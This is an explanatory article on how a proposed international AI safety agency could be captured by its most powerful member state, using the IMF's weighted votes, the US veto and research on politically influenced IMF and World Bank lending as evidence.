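# Capture of an international AI agency by its most powerful member state

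## What an international AI agency would be, and what it means to capture one

An international AI agency is a proposed organisation of states that would set safety standards for the most capable AI systems and check whether companies and governments follow them. No such agency exists as of December 2026. Politicians, researchers and heads of AI companies have suggested many versions, often modelled on an older organisation. A frequent choice is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

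Organisations of this kind have members of very unequal power, and in AI the United States and China are far ahead of the rest. An agency meant to serve all its members might come to serve one of them, an outcome usually called capture. No AI agency has a record to examine, so most of the evidence on how capture works comes from older bodies with a dominant member, such as the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the UN Security Council and the IAEA.

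### What the agency would do

The most prominent current proposal is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a joint appeal published by the President of the Republic of Finland. "Frontier" models are the most capable ones at a given time. The prime minister of Norway and the president and prime minister of Finland launched the appeal on 21 September 2026, as world leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed at the launch, including the heads of government of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore, and the presidents of Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan.

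The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before they release a model, with independent evaluators who get enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds. "Enable verification" could mean a corps of international inspectors or only common methods for national ones. The Call contains nothing on membership, votes, budget or headquarters, so it leaves open who would control the institution.

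Proposals of this type give an agency some mix of four jobs. It would set standards for what tests a developer must run, which results count as dangerous, and at what capability level the duties begin. It would test models, or accredit people who do, for example to see whether a system can help a user make a biological weapon. It would verify that companies and states have done what they reported. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) describes proposals in which inspectors would also monitor advanced AI chips, much as the IAEA tracks uranium. Finally, it would convene governments when a model crosses a threshold or something goes badly wrong.

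Each of these jobs involves decisions that a powerful member would care about. A slightly higher threshold might exempt its own companies' next model. Test results have commercial and military value to whoever reads them first. Inspectors choose where to go, and if nobody calls a meeting, the member avoids any awkward demand that might have come out of it.

An international AI agency would probably leave punishment to other bodies. As Wasil points out, the IAEA does not discipline states itself. It investigates, reports and can refer a case to the UN Security Council, where the major powers decide what happens next. An AI agency on the same pattern would mostly produce findings, so a dominant state would have reason to steer those findings and the standards behind them.

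### What the UN already has

Two UN bodies do a milder version of this work. One, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 members from all five UN regions and a three-year remit to report on the evidence. Its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, presented its first report in July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the co-chairs left out policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the panel's evidence.

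The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is the political counterpart. The General Assembly established it in resolution 79/325 as a meeting of all 193 member states, which companies, researchers and civil society groups also attend. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Its co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, issued an 18-page summary in September. It has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

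The Panel assesses evidence and the Dialogue discusses what to do about it, but neither has enforcement powers, such as the power to inspect a laboratory or block a model's release. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, groups 49 proposals for new AI bodies under seven institutional models. The Panel fits the model it calls scientific consensus-building, and the Dialogue fits political consensus-building. The institution in the Call would go further and coordinate, perhaps even enforce, standards. The review leaves open whether such a body should decide by consensus or by simple majority.

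States take part in the Dialogue on formally equal terms. *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (NYU Center on International Cooperation, 2026) argues that this equality gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but also causes its main difficulty, because when every state takes part, it is hard to agree on more than the minimum they will all accept. A dominant state has only modest reasons to capture a forum like this. The more power members gave to a successor, the more reason a dominant state would have to capture it.

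### Influence and capture

Large members have influence in every organisation they join. They pay more of the budget, send bigger delegations and employ more of the world's specialists, and the other members want things from them. If the United States persuaded an AI agency to adopt an American testing method because it was the best available, that would be ordinary influence.

A member state has captured an organisation when the organisation's decisions regularly follow that member's wishes where its rules or mandate would have led to a different decision. Suppose an agency's rules require it to convene governments whenever a model passes a certain score on a test of hacking skill. An American model passes, the US government objects, and the agency's director finds a reason to order more tests instead. If this happens once, the director has given in to pressure, but if it happens whenever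 the model is American and never when it is Chinese or French, the United States has captured that part of the agency, even though every member still has its vote and nobody has changed a rule.

Under this definition, a member can also capture the organisation without breaking any rule. If it has a treaty right to veto decisions, and its vetoes regularly stop the organisation from doing what the mandate calls for, the outcome is still capture, even though the founders agreed to it in advance. But a veto can only block decisions, so a state that wants the agency to act, for example by inspecting a rival's data centres, has to find the votes or some other means.

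Formal influence is the power that the founding treaty or rules give a member, such as votes, vetoes and reserved seats. Informal influence is power that a member exercises outside the rules, for example by pressuring staff, making private deals or threatening to leave. The distinction is central to *Controlling Institutions* (2011), the political scientist Randall Stone's study of the IMF, the World Trade Organization and the European Union. Stone found both kinds of influence in all three, and argues that informal practices exist primarily to serve powerful states, while formal rules generally protect weak ones.

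In Stone's account, formal rules and informal procedures coexist because of states' outside options, meaning what they can do without the organisation. A state with a good outside option cannot credibly promise to obey a rule that hurts it on a matter it cares about intensely, because everyone knows it could walk away. Organisations therefore develop informal procedures that accommodate such states and keep them inside. The formal rules still govern most of the business on most days.

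Informal influence can be considerable even where formal powers are minimal. Stone describes the United States as having substantial control over the agenda of the G7, the club of large industrial democracies. Other members deferred to its proposals, so "consensus" worked quite differently from unanimous voting. Washington could also gain leverage by threatening to take a discussion to another group, such as the G20. Someone who read only the procedures of such a body would learn little about who ran it. Likewise, a charter that gave each country one vote would not settle who ran an AI agency.

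### The channels

A dominant member can affect an organisation's decisions through five main channels:

- Votes and vetoes allow a member to block decisions or, with enough allies, to pass them.
- Money gives a member leverage when it withholds the dues it owes, or ties voluntary payments to purposes of its own choosing.
- Leadership and staff become a channel when a member picks the organisation's head, forces one out, or fills senior posts with people it trusts.
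- Technical help and intelligence create dependence wherever the organisation cannot do its work without experts, equipment or secret information from one government.
- Control of the headquarters gives the host country a say over who may enter to work or attend meetings, and physical proximity to everything that goes on inside.

The threat to leave can strengthen any of these, and it is as credible as the member's outside option is good.

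Technical help may matter more for AI than in most fields. The US government already has its own access to the models. Tanner and colleagues describe a June 2026 executive order that sets up a voluntary scheme for developers to give federal agencies up to 30 days of access before release. A separate federal centre has testing agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A new international agency would start with much less. It might well have to borrow American evaluators, or rely on American results, to find out whether an American model had crossed a threshold.

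### Three questions for each case

One can distinguish capture from ordinary influence in any organisation by asking what the dominant state wanted, what the organisation would have done without its influence, and through which channel the state changed the outcome.

Public statements, archives and memoirs often give a fair idea of what a government wanted, and sometimes of how it tried to get it. It is much harder to establish what the organisation would have done without that government's influence, because nobody can observe it.

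One difficulty in identifying capture is that a member may get its way because others agree with it. Stone writes that US influence in international organisations rests on consensus among the major players. A decision that suits the United States may suit Germany and Japan just as well, and they might have pushed it through without US support. Counting how often the strongest member ends up on the winning side will therefore tend to exaggerate its control.

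Threats create the opposite error, since a threat that works is never carried out. An official might quietly drop a critical report, expecting that it would drive away the agency's largest contributor. That contributor has cast no veto and withheld no money, and it may not even have contacted the official, so the relationship looks harmonious from outside. Measuring control by vetoes, withheld payments or walkouts therefore misses the cases in which control was most complete.

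Stone gets around this by looking for exceptions. Where an organisation has precise rules, the rules roughly show what it would ordinarily do, and a researcher can see who is excused from them. For the IMF, he predicts that American informal influence will be visible when the United States pushes for exceptions, that only important countries will receive them, and that they will come when the borrower urgently needs the money. That pattern is hard to explain as simple agreement among members, since the same members approved the rules.

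The method can miss the influence of a state that shaped the rules to suit itself at the founding, because that state would need few exceptions later and would appear simply to be complying. The method also works best with a long record of comparable decisions, which an AI agency would lack in its early years. The agency's thresholds would rest on tests that experts still dispute, so a director who approved a model with little scrutiny could plausibly call the decision a technical judgement, and perhaps it would be one.

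### The price of the strongest member

An international AI agency would have little to govern if the leading AI power didn't join. The United States has about three quarters of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, by the UN Panel's figures, and most of the rest is in China. A day after the Call's launch, the United States, China, Britain, Japan and India had not signed it, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI that same week, according to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns for limits on AI. The Irish Times reported in *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) that China was not opposed to oversight within a UN framework.

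A state that can do without the agency can set terms for joining. It could ask for a veto, the headquarters, a say in choosing the director, or limits on what inspectors may see at home. If the other states refuse, they may be left with an agency that oversees mainly themselves, but accepting the terms may let the powerful state capture the agency from the start. Each leading power might also prefer a body built around itself. OpenAI has proposed a US-led forum, and 29 countries have signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed.

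The other states have some leverage. AI companies want to sell in their markets, and Aguirre urges governments to shut out those that fail basic safety requirements. Companies may also cooperate where their government does not. In November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft joined six governments, none of them the United States, in the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), which committed them to a common framework for evaluating frontier models. But the declaration left oversight with "competent national authorities", and for an American company developing a model at home, that would most obviously mean an American authority. Other states might use market access to get test results for an agency, but they could not easily use it to get inspectors into a data centre in Texas if the US government objected.

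Stone sees a version of this dilemma in every organisation that has to deal with American power. An organisation that strays too far from US policy risks irrelevance. His example is the Security Council, which the United States sidelined when it failed to support American policy in the former Yugoslavia and Iraq. If an organisation follows US policy too closely, it loses legitimacy, as he thinks the IMF did in much of the developing world.

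That loss hurts the dominant state too, because an organisation is useful to a powerful member largely for the credibility it lends. An agency's finding that a Chinese laboratory had broken the rules would carry little weight in Brasília or Jakarta if people there assumed that Washington had written it. A far-sighted government would hold back for that reason, but the temptation to intervene will be strongest when the model in question is its own.

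## The IMF's weighted votes and the US veto

The IMF lends to governments that run short of foreign currency, usually on condition that they change their economic policies. It has 191 member states, and the United States has had the most votes since it was founded. Votes and vetoes are the easiest channel of influence to measure, and they are easier to measure at the IMF than almost anywhere else because the IMF publishes each member's exact number of votes. The United States has enough votes to block the biggest decisions, but far too few to control ordinary loans.

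### How quotas become votes

Each member pays the IMF a quota that roughly reflects its relative size in the world economy. It gets one vote for every 100,000 SDR of quota (the SDR is the IMF's unit of account, worth about $1.30 at the end of 2024). Every member also gets 1,452 basic votes. *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November* (Yaregal, 2026) puts Ethiopia's quota at SDR 300.7 million. Ethiopia therefore has 3,007 quota votes and 4,459 votes in total, or 0.09% of all votes. Tuvalu has 1,477 votes, all but 25 of them basic.

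The founders gave each member 250 basic votes as a concession to the legal equality of states. That number stayed the same for decades while quotas grew, and *Voting power in the governance of the International Monetary Fund* (Leech, 2002) calculates that basic votes fell from over 14% of the total in 1956 to 2.1% in 1999. A reform agreed in 2008 raised them and fixed their share, which is now about 5.5%. Basic votes reduce the largest members' voting share only slightly. The United States has 17.4% of quotas and 16.5% of votes.

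The table shows the shares on 30 April 2025 alongside Leech's figures for 1999. The 2025 shares come from *Appendix I. International Reserves* (2025), part of the IMF's annual report.

| Member | Votes in 2025 | Share in 2025 | Share in 1999 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 831,394 | 16.49% | 17.55% |
| Japan | 309,657 | 6.14% | 6.30% |
| China | 306,281 | 6.08% | 2.22% |
| India | 132,596 | 2.63% | 1.98% |

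Formally, all power lies with the Board of Governors, where each member has one governor, usually its finance minister or central bank head. The governors keep a few decisions, such as changing quotas, and leave nearly everything else to an Executive Board of 25 directors, which meets several times a week. Seven directors represent one country each: the United States, Japan, China, Germany, France, Britain and Saudi Arabia. The other 18 represent groups of countries. Each of these 18 has to cast the group's votes as one block, so a country that disagrees with its director can't vote separately. The three directors who represent 45 African countries together cast 4.6% of the votes, less than Germany's director casts alone.

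### What 16.5% of the votes can stop

The IMF approves loans and settles most other business by simple majority. Major decisions require a special majority of 70% or 85%, as the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* explains. The 70% rule covers some financial matters, such as the interest that borrowers pay. Changing quotas or amending the IMF's charter requires 85%, and an amendment also needs the consent of three-fifths of the members.

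The United States holds 16.49% of the IMF's votes, so if it opposes a decision that requires 85% of the votes, the other members can reach only 83.51%. This gives the United States a blocking share, which no other member has (without Japan, the rest still have almost 94%). The United States would lose its veto if its share fell to 15% or less, because the others could then reach 85% without it.

Several countries acting together can also block. Germany, France, Italy, Spain and the Netherlands together have 16.0% of the votes. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa have 14.1%, just too little to block. But a group of five has to reach an agreement and keep to it while the other side makes offers to individual members.

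The United States has much less power over ordinary loans, which it can neither approve nor block alone. Even if the directors for all the G7 countries voted together, they would have only 43.5% of the votes, including those the Italian and Canadian directors cast for neighbouring countries. In 2021 the Board kept Kristalina Georgieva as the IMF's managing director after allegations that she had interfered with a World Bank report to favour China. GZERO Media's *Should China get more IMF power?* reports that the United States and Japan strongly objected to keeping her.

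The IMF's directors seldom vote, preferring to talk until they reach a consensus. Leech argues that voting shares still matter, because the directors all know how a vote would come out and bargain accordingly.

### Voting power as opposed to votes

A member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to how often its vote matters. Suppose an organisation has three members, A with 50 votes, B with 30 and C with 20, and a proposal needs more than 50 votes to pass. A can pass it with B, with C or with both, but B and C can't pass it without A because together they have exactly 50.

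The Banzhaf index, a common measure of voting power, counts swings. A member has a swing in a winning group if the group would lose without it. If only A and B vote yes, or only A and C, both have a swing. If all three vote yes, only A has one, because A could still win with either of the others. That makes three swings for A, one for B and one for C. The index is each member's share of the five swings, which is 60% for A and 20% each for B and C.

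The Shapley-Shubik index is instead based on the order in which members back a proposal. In each possible order, the member whose votes take the total over the threshold gets the credit. Three members can line up in six orders. B tips the vote in A-B-C, C tips it in A-C-B, and A tips it in the other four (B-A-C, B-C-A, C-A-B and C-B-A). So A scores 4/6, or 67%, while B and C score 1/6 each, or 17%.

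Both indices give A more than its 50% share of the votes, and B's ten extra votes give it no more power than C on either index. If the threshold rises to 85 votes, a proposal passes only when all three members support it. Each member has a swing in that one group, and whoever votes last tips the result, so both indices give every member a third of the power. A can still block any proposal, but now B and C can too. Of the eight possible combinations of yes and no votes, only one now passes a proposal, down from three.

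Leech calculated the voting power of the IMF's 178 members in 1999, using the Banzhaf index. Under simple majority, the United States had 17.55% of the votes but 25.4% of the power in the Board of Governors and 22.3% in the Executive Board. Every other member had a slightly smaller share of the power than of the votes. This is because the remaining votes are split among 177 countries and partly cancel out when those countries disagree, so one large block often decides the outcome. The American vote could change the outcome in 76% of the possible divisions among the other members, and the Japanese vote in 17%. Leech calculated that the IMF would have to cut the American share of votes to about 14% to bring American power down to 17.55%.

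At an 85% threshold, the same index puts the United States at 3.573% and Japan at 3.565%. Leech therefore separates the power to prevent a decision from the power to get one passed, following the sociologist James Coleman. The United States can block any decision at this threshold, but its power to get one passed is almost zero, about the same as every other member's. Only about one in 80,000 of the possible combinations of yes and no votes would reach 85%. Leech concludes that the veto works against American interests, and that the United States would have more influence if the IMF decided everything by simple majority.

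In the negotiations that created the IMF, the Americans wanted major decisions to require an 80% majority. This gave them a veto, since they expected to hold about a third of the votes. The economist John Maynard Keynes, who led the British delegation, warned in 1943 that the rule would hinder changes the Americans wanted as much as it helped them stop changes they disliked, but they insisted on it. In 1969 the members raised the threshold to 85%, which let the United States contribute a smaller share and keep its veto.

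The American negotiators' judgment may have been a better guide to their interests than the index is. The calculation assumes that every member is as likely to vote yes as no, independently of the rest. On that assumption, almost any group that reaches 85% only just reaches it, so even Japan appears able to block nearly everything. Real proposals usually come to a vote after long negotiation and with broad support, so they can pass without Japan but not without the United States. The political scientists Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis have objected more generally that such indices leave out what members want and so can't explain what they do. Leech replies that the indices are a tool for designing institutions and aren't meant to model behaviour.

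Whether a veto is worth its drawbacks depends on whether a state cares more about getting the organisation to act or about being safe from it. The leading AI power would probably fear an agency's unwelcome decisions more than it hoped for welcome ones, and so would ask for a high voting threshold, as the Americans did in the 1940s.

### The 2010 reform and the wait for Congress

In October 2010 the G20 finance ministers, including the US Treasury Secretary, met in Gyeongju, South Korea, and agreed to double IMF quotas and shift votes towards the large emerging economies. According to the IMF's *Questions and Answers*, they also agreed to give those economies more seats on the Executive Board. The Board of Governors approved the package that year. Because the package amended the IMF's charter, it could take effect only once members with 85% of the votes had accepted it, and the US government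 could not accept it without Congress's approval.

Congress approved the reform in December 2015, and it came into force on 26 January 2016. The Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform* attributes the delay largely to a five-year struggle between the US executive and legislative branches. During the delay, China set up its own development bank, the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. The United States stood to lose little voting power from the reform. Its share was 16.74% in April 2015, according to the IMF's *Executive Directors and voting power* (2015), and is only a quarter of a point lower now.

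This episode is not a clear example of a state steering an organisation, because the American administration had negotiated the deal that Congress then held up by not acting. Where a decision requires national ratification, a large member's legislature can block it by doing nothing, even against the wishes of its own government and without anyone casting a veto at the IMF.

Much the same has happened with the next increase. In December 2023 the governors proposed raising every quota by 50%, which would leave the shares, and the US veto, as they are. The increase needs the consent of members with 85% of quotas. By 29 October 2025, 132 members with 72.78% of quotas had consented, including China, Japan and India but not the United States, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025). If every remaining member except the United States consented, the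 total would reach only 82.6%.

In May 2026 the Executive Board extended the deadline again, to 15 November. *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026) reported that a month before that date the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, was still seeking approval from Congress. The delay has done limited harm so far, because most of the governments that lend to the IMF under separate agreements have extended those agreements, and the IMF considers its resources adequate for now.

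Members have made even less progress on changing the shares themselves. In October 2024 the ministers who guide the IMF expected the Executive Board to develop "possible approaches" to a realignment by June 2025. In April 2025 they asked instead for principles by spring 2026, which the Bretton Woods Project (2025), a group critical of the IMF, called a downgrade. The ministers endorsed the principles in April 2026. Under these principles, quota shares should better reflect members' positions in the world economy, but reforms should be gradual and "widely acceptable", and no single review should change too much (IMF, 2026). Bessent accepts that a realignment should reflect economic weight, but wants it to include a new quota formula.

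### Should the largest lender have a veto?

The case for weighted voting is that the IMF lends its members' money. If borrowers could outvote lenders, they might approve loans on terms that put the money at risk, and the lenders would contribute less. The United States pays the largest quota, and its share of the votes is well below its share of the world economy, about a quarter at market exchange rates.

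This is a good argument for giving large contributors many votes, but it supports the present distribution less well. China produces about a sixth of world output but has 6% of the votes, so its voting share falls much further short of its economic weight than the United States' does. Quotas are also only part of what members lend. By the IMF's figures, Japan provides 18.4% of the IMF's main standing credit lines, and China provides 8.7% of those and 10.9% of a separate set of bilateral loans. None of this lending earns them votes. A member also can't gain votes just by offering a bigger quota, because changing quotas takes 85% of the votes.

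The main objection to the system is that the country that benefits most from the shares can veto any change to them. A realignment that cut the US share of votes to 15% would need American consent, however far the country's economic weight had fallen. An AI agency would have the same problem if it based votes on members' computing power at its founding and then required an 85% majority to revise them.

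The American veto may not be the only obstacle to realigning votes. Nordquist and Christoph (2024), writing for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, describe both the United States and Japan as reluctant to increase China's role substantially. European countries would also lose votes in a realignment. Japan, Germany, France and Britain together hold 19.5% of the votes, enough to stop a realignment even if the United States supported it. The slow pace of reform is therefore weak evidence that the United States has captured the IMF, since several other members want the same outcome and have the votes to get it. The veto also can't explain favouritism in lending, because loans need only a simple majority. If America's allies do get easier loans, as several studies cited in the Congressional Research Service's *China’s Role in the International Financial Institutions* suggest, the United States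 must be getting its way with other members' support or by informal means.

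## Whether IMF and World Bank lending follows US interests

The United States doesn't have enough votes to approve or block an ordinary IMF loan by itself. If its friends still borrow on easier terms than other countries in similar economic trouble, it probably has influence beyond its votes. Since the 1990s researchers have looked for such favouritism at the IMF and at the World Bank, which lends for development and also has the United States as its largest shareholder. Most have found some, but the effects are usually modest, and several disappear when researchers measure closeness to the United States differently.

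### Who gets a loan

Thacker (1999), in *The High Politics of IMF Lending*, ran the first systematic test of whether IMF lending follows US interests. He recorded whether each of 87 developing countries received one of the IMF's two standard types of loan in each year from 1985 to 1994. He measured a country's closeness to the United States using only its UN General Assembly votes on the ten to fifteen resolutions a year that the US State Department had listed as important and had lobbied other governments about. A vote with the United States counted as 1, a vote against it as 0, and an abstention or absence as a half. A country's score was its average for the year.

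Thacker tested whether the United States rewards countries that already agree with it or countries that move towards it, wherever they started. Over the whole decade, only movement had a statistically significant effect on whether a country got a loan, after he controlled for debts, income and the balance of payments. Switching one key vote in ten to the US side raised the odds of a loan by about a third. The table gives his estimates for a country that is average in every other respect.

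| Earlier score | Chance of a loan if the new score is 0 | If it is 0.5 | If it is 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 6.5% | 21.3% | 51.3% |
| 0.5 | 2.7% | 9.9% | 29.8% |
| 1 | 1.1% | 4.2% | 14.7% |

A former opponent that moved halfway toward the US position had a better chance of getting an IMF loan than an ally that had agreed with the United States all along. Thacker links this to the Cold War, when Washington wanted to draw countries away from the Soviet Union. In a separate analysis of 1990 to 1994, steady agreement also improved a country's chances.

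Most countries move much less than the extreme cases in the table. Thacker's coefficients imply that a country that started at 0.5 and moved one standard deviation (about 0.16) towards the United States would raise its chance of a loan from about 10% to 14%. US exports to a country and American firms' investments there made no detectable difference, so if the United States was steering loans, its reasons seem to have been more diplomatic than commercial.

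Thacker infers American pressure from the pattern of loans rather than observing it. A government that is opening its markets or holding its first free elections might start to vote with the United States and also become more attractive to the IMF, without American pressure. He added measures of democracy and economic openness to check this, and movement toward voting with the United States still had an effect, though in a smaller sample.

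### How soon the IMF forgives

The IMF pays out its loans in instalments and usually suspends payments when a borrower misses its targets. The Executive Board decides whether to restart payments and can soften the targets. Stone (2004), in *The Political Economy of IMF Lending in Africa*, therefore expected politics to affect mainly how long a suspension lasted. He used monthly data on 53 African countries from 1990 to 2000.

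Economic trouble, such as a sharp fall in a country's reserves, helped to predict when the IMF would suspend payments. But US foreign aid predicted how long the country would wait for the money to resume, while measures of whether it was meeting its conditions did not. One standard deviation more aid went with a wait that was shorter by between less than one month and 3.5 months. Stone's best estimate is that the wait fell from almost 24 months for the least-aided countries to less than six for the most-aided. The larger estimate describes one very unusual ally, Egypt, which received about $2 billion a year in the early 1990s, when the sample average was $32 million.

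Voting with the United States at the UN made no significant difference to the wait, but voting with France made a difference of more than seven months between the countries that did so least and most often. Stone's best estimate is that members of the CFA franc zone, whose currency France guarantees, waited almost 17 months less and Commonwealth members about a year less, though the Commonwealth estimate is very imprecise. France and Britain seem to have favored their former colonies much as the United States favored the governments it aided.

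Stone found that the IMF was most lenient with countries that had powerful patrons. This counts against a rival explanation, that IMF staff are lenient because lending justifies their budget. If that were the reason, they should be strictest with important countries, where the large shareholders watch most closely. Stone also found that countries with more US aid had their programmes suspended more often, which fits his argument that a borrower that expects quick forgiveness has less reason to keep its promises. French and British aid had no such effect, which suggests that the suspensions did not happen simply because aid made economic policy worse.

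### Fewer conditions

American influence might also affect what borrowers have to promise. Dreher and Jensen (2007), in *Independent Actor or Agent?*, examined 206 letters of intent from 1997 to 2003, in which 38 borrowing governments set out the policies they would follow. They measured a country's closeness to the United States by how often the two both voted yes or both voted no in the UN General Assembly.

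The average programme contained just over 22 conditions. In the working-paper version of the study, Dreher and Jensen estimate that a country that always voted with the United States would face about three fewer conditions than one that never did. No two real borrowers are that far apart. The estimate implies that a country that voted with the United States 20 percentage points more often than another would face about 0.6 fewer conditions. Programmes contained slightly more conditions when an election was near, but the increase was smaller for governments that voted with the United States.

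Closeness to the United States had no effect on the number of performance criteria, the targets a borrower must meet to receive its next instalment. Closer countries did have fewer structural benchmarks, which are detailed reforms that a government can fail to carry out without automatically losing the money. They thus seem to have escaped some of the less binding demands. They may also have received easier targets, but counting conditions can't show this, because a harsh limit on government spending and a mild one each count as one condition.

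The count can also mislead because American interests sometimes favour more conditions for a friendly country rather than fewer. Park and Stone, in *Lobbying for Conditionality*, found that IMF programmes contained more financial conditions when US financial firms lobbied narrowly on banking issues, and fewer conditions when the same firms lobbied more broadly.

*Pleasing the Principal* (2021), by Richard Clark and Lindsay Dolan, linked alignment with the United States to lighter World Bank conditions. *The Geopolitics of Debt Sustainability Analysis* (2025), by Cheng, Rosendorff and Shim, cites that study for the idea that staff may design programmes to suit the United States without explicit pressure, because they want to please it. The same could happen at the IMF. Dreher and Jensen point out that its staff know where the majorities on the Executive Board lie and discuss contentious points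 before a proposal reaches the Board.

But the same pattern would appear if the staff shared the US Treasury's economic views, or if they chose whatever was least likely to be overturned. The remedy depends on the cause. Protecting staff from reprisals would help if they feared the United States, but would do very little if they agreed with it.

### When staff override the formula

Studies of loans have to guess how the IMF would have treated a country without American influence. Debt ratings make this easier because they are based mostly on a formula. The IMF and the World Bank jointly rate the risk that a low-income country will be unable to pay its debts. Their staff first classify the country's capacity to carry debt as weak, medium or strong, then forecast its debt and compare the forecast with a threshold. On one measure, the threshold is 30% of GDP for a country with weak capacity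 and 55% for one with strong capacity. A country is at low risk if it stays below its thresholds even in bad scenarios, at moderate risk if it crosses them only in bad scenarios, and at high risk if it crosses them in the main forecast. A country already behind on its payments or restructuring its debt is in distress. Staff can then change the rating, particularly in borderline cases.

Lang and Presbitero (2018), in *Room for discretion?*, compared the official ratings with those the formula would have produced, using internal data on all such analyses from December 2006 to January 2015 (377 of them, according to Cheng and colleagues). Countries politically aligned with the institutions' major shareholders were more likely to receive a better rating than the formula's, especially in election years and when the formula's result was not clear-cut.

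This is stronger evidence than a correlation between votes and loans, because it isolates the step where staff replaced the rule with their own judgment. Some of the overrides may still have been right. Staff often know things about a country that the formula leaves out, and they might know more about countries that work closely with Western governments. The favoured countries were also aligned with the major shareholders in general, so the result isn't specific to the United States. Lang and Presbitero found that the staff's own bureaucratic incentives influenced the overrides too.

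In a preliminary paper of September 2025, Cheng and colleagues extended this work to 1,013 analyses of 78 countries from 2005 to 2024. They controlled for the main economic data rather than recomputing the formula's rating. They measured alignment by US aid and by distance from the United States on a scale estimated from UN votes, where borrowers are up to about five units away. Each additional unit of distance from the United States was associated with about 85% higher odds of a worse rating, while each additional unit from China was associated with roughly half the odds. Countries that received more American aid got better ratings, and those that received more Chinese aid got worse ones.

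The rest of their evidence is weaker. They found no consistent bias in growth forecasts. The abstract reports more optimistic debt forecasts for countries aligned with the United States, but once they adjust for later data revisions, neither US aid nor voting distance has a statistically significant effect on those forecasts. There is stronger evidence that countries close to China get more pessimistic debt forecasts. Two of three methods support this finding, but only when closeness is measured by UN votes rather than by the amount of Chinese lending.

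Chinese loans may also involve real risks. The paper raises the possibility that secretive governments prefer secretive lenders and would get poor ratings anyway. To rule this out, it tests whether the bias shrank after the 2010 agreement to shift IMF votes towards China. Some estimates do move in that direction, but China did not receive the votes until 2016, so the votes themselves can't have caused a change that began right after 2010, though staff might conceivably have anticipated them.

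The two institutions were revising the rating system in 2026. The IMF's *Review of Bank-Fund Debt Sustainability Framework for Low Income Countries* (2026) still has staff apply their judgment to the formula's signals before the final rating, but it proposes flagging unreliable debt data, partly to treat countries more even-handedly. In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the political economist C. Randall Henning recommends separating economic analysis more clearly from political judgment and adopting set procedures for how staff use their judgment. This separation would at least show outsiders which parts of a rating came from the formula and which from discretion. An AI agency could do the same by publishing a model's test result next to the agency director's decision.

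### Stone's model of informal control

Even if the United States can get its way outside the rules, it leaves most decisions alone. In *Controlling Institutions*, Stone explains this as a bargain between the leading state and the weaker members.

1. The leading state has a better outside option than the other members, so it can ask for special treatment.
2. The weaker members accept formal rules that favour them somewhat, giving them more say than their power alone would earn. In return, they tolerate informal control by the leading state in the cases it cares about most.
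3. In ordinary cases the leading state lets the rules operate, because predictable rules serve its long-term interests too.
4. In an urgent case it may, in Stone's words, "intervene and assume temporary control". Others give way because they would rather lose this decision than lose the leading state.
5. If the leading state intervenes too often, the weaker members stop seeing any benefit in belonging, so it has a reason to ration itself.

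To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a weaker member gains 3 points from every decision made by the rules and loses 12 from every decision the leading state takes over. If the leading state takes over one decision in ten, the member gains 27 points and loses 12 over ten decisions, so it stays. At one in five, it gains 24 and loses 24, and above that rate it would do better to leave. The leading state will therefore save its interventions for the cases that matter most to it.

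Stone's 2004 article gives Pakistan as an example. The IMF stopped lending to Pakistan after the country tested a nuclear weapon, and resumed after it agreed in 2001 to cooperate with the American-led campaign against the Taliban. Pakistan's economic management was poor throughout. This is what the model predicts, although one well-chosen case can't show how common such interventions are.

Copelovitch and Powers (2021), in *Do We Really Know What We Think We Know About the Politics*, dispute the role of the outside option, which is the United States' ability to lend directly to a country in a financial crisis, for example through its central bank. They argue that other members worry less that the United States will lend directly than that it will ask the IMF to pay before doing all it can alone. Its ability to lend directly then weakens its case for an IMF loan.

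The disagreement partly depends on who suffers when the leading state acts alone. An American bailout saves the other members money, so the possibility of one hardly threatens them, whereas a US withdrawal from the IMF would hurt them badly. An international AI agency would be closer to the second case, because it would have little to govern without the United States.

### What a UN vote measures

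Copelovitch and Powers also question the evidence for American favouritism. Much of it rests on voting in the UN General Assembly, and they find almost no simple relationship between that and IMF lending. Between 1981 and 2017, the correlation between a borrower's voting distance from the United States and the size of its loan was -0.07, which means that voting distance accounts for about half a percent of the variation in loan size. The correlation between voting distance and the number and weight of the loan's conditions was -0.03.

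Raw correlations like these don't settle much, because a friendly country in mild trouble and a hostile one in deep trouble might get loans of the same size, and the favouritism would show up only after controlling for their economies. The paper makes a more serious challenge by replacing UN votes with two other measures of shared interests, the similarity of two countries' treaties and the overlap in their memberships of international organisations. With these measures, the evidence of American influence becomes mixed, and in some models countries whose interests are further from those of the United States are more likely to get a programme, and get larger ones.

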